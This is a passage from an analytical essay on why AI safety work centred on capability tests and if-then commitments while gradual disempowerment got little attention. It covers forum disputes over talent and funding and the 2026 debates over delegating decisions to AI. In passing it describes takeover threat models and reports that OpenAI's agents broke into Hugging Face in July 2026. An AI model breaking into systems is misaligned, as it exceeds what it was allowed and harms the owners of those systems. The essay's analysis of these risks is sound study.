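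Ignorance can't explain why the plans by Shevlane and colleagues in 2023 and by Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside. Shah and colleagues define a structural risk as a harm that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This is close to the counterfactual that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019. Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the idea, also co-wrote both plans.

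Both stated reasons concern who could fix structural risks and how, rather than how hard the risks are to measure. This fits the third explanation best. Most of the authors are technical researchers at an AI company, and the plan covers technical research. They couldn't make 200 lenders keep their loan officers, and they say that technical solutions need effective governance too. They also expect some of their work to help indirectly. For example, if engineers could train a model towards any chosen target, a government could require models to follow rules that are hard to state precisely.

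The way the plan sorts dangers suggests that the available remedies affected how its authors saw them. They say they drew the four areas so that similar remedies would work within each one. Dangers that share no remedy therefore tend to end up together, in a category that looks large and untidy. This is partly why there is a complaint that each structural risk needs its own approach. If the authors had sorted the dangers by who gets hurt, or by how quickly, delegation might have appeared beside other slow harms to institutions.

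Like several US state laws, the plan describes severe harms as "incidents", even though it did not need a legislature's approval. The word fits an attack or a power cut better than five years of increasing delegation to AI.

### The dispute over talent and funding

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where Karnofsky's essay appeared, made the boldest claim about where people and money went in the comments under the essay. He wrote that about three years earlier, people worried about AI had to choose between two plans. One was to persuade governments to start slowing AI development immediately. The other was to get companies and governments to promise safeguards if models became dangerous. METR and Apollo would supply the tests, and people inside companies and governments would secure the promises.

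Habryka says around 60% of talent and funding went to the second plan, and he calls this the decision that most affected where people in AI safety worked. His figure is an impression, though he had evaluated both METR and Apollo for grants and talked to many people who were thinking of joining them. He is also a long-standing critic of the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes him calling Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable".

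Several people disputed the picture:

- **Holden Karnofsky** replied that work on evaluations began before the idea of if-then commitments and attracted more resources at almost every point. Evaluations also have uses that don't depend on anyone's promises. He thinks most people in AI safety work on neither, and he described Anthropic's policy as an "organizing framework" for safety work, which doesn't mean the work would have been pointless without it.
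- **Beth Barnes**, METR's founder, said that only two or three of METR's current staff had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety before they joined. She contrasted this with Anthropic, and named about 30 people there with years of such experience.
- **Other commenters** pointed to organisations that had kept working directly on misaligned AI, such as Redwood Research, and said that METR and Apollo had moved away from the promise-based plan at least a year earlier. One noted that Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than either.

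Another commenter answered Barnes by listing 14 people at METR, including her, who had been around the field for years. Barnes objected that many of them had come straight from a degree or from work that wasn't technical safety research. Habryka said he had never meant only technical researchers, because he thinks organisers and communicators are more valuable. He agreed that Anthropic and OpenAI had taken more talent than METR.

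The percentage depends heavily on who is counted. Habryka excluded AI companies when he defended the 60% figure. When he later included them, he estimated that almost half of all safety talent works at Anthropic, where he believes the scaling policy guided most safety work in 2024 and 2025.

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, half of them at AI companies, and 300 of the 500 outside the companies work on tests or commitments. The outside share is 60%. If 100 of the 500 company researchers also count, the share for the whole field is 40%. If 400 count, because a scaling policy influenced their priorities in some way, it is 70%. Karnofsky and Habryka could agree on what each person does and still disagree about the overall share.

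Even if the 60% figure is right, it measures a move between two plans that were mainly about the same danger. Habryka wanted people to tell policymakers directly about the risk of extinction. He also favoured making developers liable for harm, taxing chips and halting the construction of data centres. He wasn't asking anyone to study how lenders use AI, so if everyone had followed his advice in 2023, gradual disempowerment might have received no more attention than it did.

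In its old policy, Anthropic seemed to promise protection against state-backed hackers. Habryka recalls warning people who wanted to beat China in AI that China would steal the most powerful models. They answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. In his view, the promise made the danger look smaller than it was, and some people chose the wrong strategy as a result.

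Another commenter had discussed the same kind of security with funders and think tanks about a year before and had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy. This person thought the interest came mostly from a report by the research institute RAND and from *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay on AI and national security. Habryka replied that he meant people outside computer security. They may both be right, since they had talked to different people, but their recollections aren't enough to show how much the policy influenced the field.

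The thread better supports the third explanation. Habryka and Karnofsky disagree about nearly everything else, but both describe if-then commitments as a plan chosen partly because more people could accept it. Karnofsky adds that he has seen almost no appetite for slowing AI down immediately. What people would accept therefore helps explain why the tool took the form of a conditional promise, but not why the condition was a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen rather than, say, a sector's dependence on AI.

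### People feared takeover and pandemics first

These fears are much older than the tests. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 lecture that machines might eventually take control. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide audience by describing an AI that pursues the wrong goal and becomes too capable to stop. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. The team that became METR began its work in 2022.

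The list of METR's staff supports the same conclusion. A commenter wrote it to show how much talent METR had absorbed, but it also shows where the tests came from. Several people on it had worked or studied at institutes concerned with dangerous AI between 2016 and 2020, and Barnes was an alignment researcher at OpenAI in 2019. They brought their worries about AI to METR. Barnes's corrections also slightly support Voß and Simons, because they show that METR hired some people with no earlier career in safety, who then joined the community around its tests.

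Some people already feared a slow loss of influence before 2022. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about structural risk in 2019, and Christiano published *What failure looks like* the same year. Their concern evidently wasn't enough to produce a tool. One reason may be that people who took both the slow and the sudden danger seriously often expected the sudden one to come first. Christiano thought a machine takeover might follow the slow phase after about a year.

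*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Mowshowitz's response to a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, divides the future into two phases. People must survive the first, then keep control of a world where AI surpasses them at almost everything. Mowshowitz considers the second phase very hard, and doubts that people who lose control by accident would like the result. Still, anyone who accepts this order has a good reason to work on sudden dangers first, even if nobody had invented capability evaluations.

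David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, is less willing to let the second problem wait. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he said the risk would be high even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. He estimated a 70–80% chance that much of what people value will be destroyed by 2100.

### Attention grew without a matching tool

Interest in slow dangers grew in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, the machine-learning conference ICML included the argument by Kulveit and colleagues among its position papers. In August 2026, OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team started a blog. In the first post, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Dean Ball, who leads the team, asks how a free society should change so that people keep their rights and agency. Ball and Ramakrishnan had earlier proposed regulating AI companies instead of models.

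The subject reached a general audience in October, when CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026). Researchers told CBS that the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment was now, and one called it "a civilization-scale problem". The headline describes the idea as unfamiliar to readers, so the article is a sign that attention is growing from a low starting point. Its reporter, Shaun Raviv, has a fellowship from the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI, so funding can evidently help draw attention to a danger without a new tool.

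In November, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and many of them think it should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the figures show that the software has fewer accidents. Ball told Mills that expecting such a handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who holds it likes the prospect. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't be content with a handover of society to AI.

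Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report on the day it appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Castro separates two questions that tend to get confused in the dispute: whether machines should govern people, and whether people should let machines make more of the decisions that people make now.

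The second question is about delegation. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone deciding on it. A lender, for example, can drop human review without anyone proposing that AI should govern. The lender might justify this with the self-driving argument, since if a model makes fewer mistakes than loan officers, each lender has a good reason to stop checking the model's decisions. Most of the November dispute, however, was about a deliberate handover to superintelligence.

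While interest in gradual disempowerment grew, companies and legislators revised the main tools but still applied them to individual models. Anthropic came closest to an exception when it included reliance on AI in its thresholds. The growth in interest counts against the strong version of the first explanation, that people can attend only to dangers they have a test for.

A weaker claim is still tenable, that people can discuss any danger but spend most of their effort where they already have tools. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Chinese companies and from universities in several countries, gives this claim some support. It lists "Social Cognition and Structural Risks" among its five main areas of risk and notes that effects on jobs and education are building up gradually. It also sensibly matches responses to dangers,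 with sustained monitoring and early adjustment for slow harms, and capability tests before release for severe harms that are hard to reverse.

The document names dangers that develop slowly, but its five priorities for joint action are model evaluations, checks on safety commitments, incident reporting, rules for agents and open models, and help for countries with less capacity. These are largely familiar tools, and long-term monitoring of social effects isn't among them. The available tools may have influenced the list, or governments may find it easier to agree on an incident report than on what AI is doing to employment.

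Sudden dangers were also getting more attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that warnings of extinction had spread well beyond AI companies, and that outsiders increasingly heard them as a safety alarm. So more people may be discussing gradual disempowerment while its share of the debate stays the same or shrinks.

Events probably also affected which dangers got attention. Kingdon found that a crisis or accident can push a problem up the agenda, and OpenAI's agents caused one in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. Delegation hasn't produced a similar event, so it would have had trouble competing with a break-in for attention even if none of these tools existed.

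### What a count could show

Counting papers, grants or agenda items by the danger they address would be better evidence than anyone's memory. Habryka's 60% doesn't do this, because it sorts people by plan instead of by danger. Public spending is a rough substitute. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and £8.5 million in 2024 for research on how society can cope with AI. But the two sums cover different periods and kinds of work, and neither shows what officials would have funded if nobody had developed capability evaluations.

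A keyword search would be misleading because the term "gradual disempowerment" became common only after Kulveit and colleagues used it as a title in January 2025. A search for it would miss both 2019 essays and show almost nothing before that date, then a steep rise. Researchers would have to read each document and classify the danger it describes. They could start from the categories in MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks from many published frameworks and has a category for loss of human agency.

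They would also need to report both shares and totals. Suppose a funder made 100 grants before 2023, 8 of them for work on slow dangers, and 400 grants afterwards, 12 of them for such work. The number of grants for slow dangers rose by half, but their share fell from 8% to 3%. Someone who believes that tools crowded out slow dangers would cite the falling share, while someone who disagrees would cite the rising number. Neither figure would show which of the three explanations was right, because a growing fear of takeover, or a new donor who shared that fear, could produce the same pattern.

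To separate the effect of tools from the effect of beliefs, researchers need a case in which the tool changed and beliefs probably didn't, at least not at the same time. Persuasion is close to such a case. OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, though both companies had largely the same evidence about how persuasive AI can be.

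Suppose OpenAI's research on the subject then fell from ten papers a year to four, while Google DeepMind's rose from five to nine. The gap between the companies would have shifted by ten papers in the direction expected under the first explanation. But if each company's output had begun to change a year before its framework did, shifting interests would more likely have caused the change in framework than resulted from it. Two companies are a small sample, and each may have had private reasons for its choice. Both publish much of their research with dates and authors' names, however, so someone could count the papers now.
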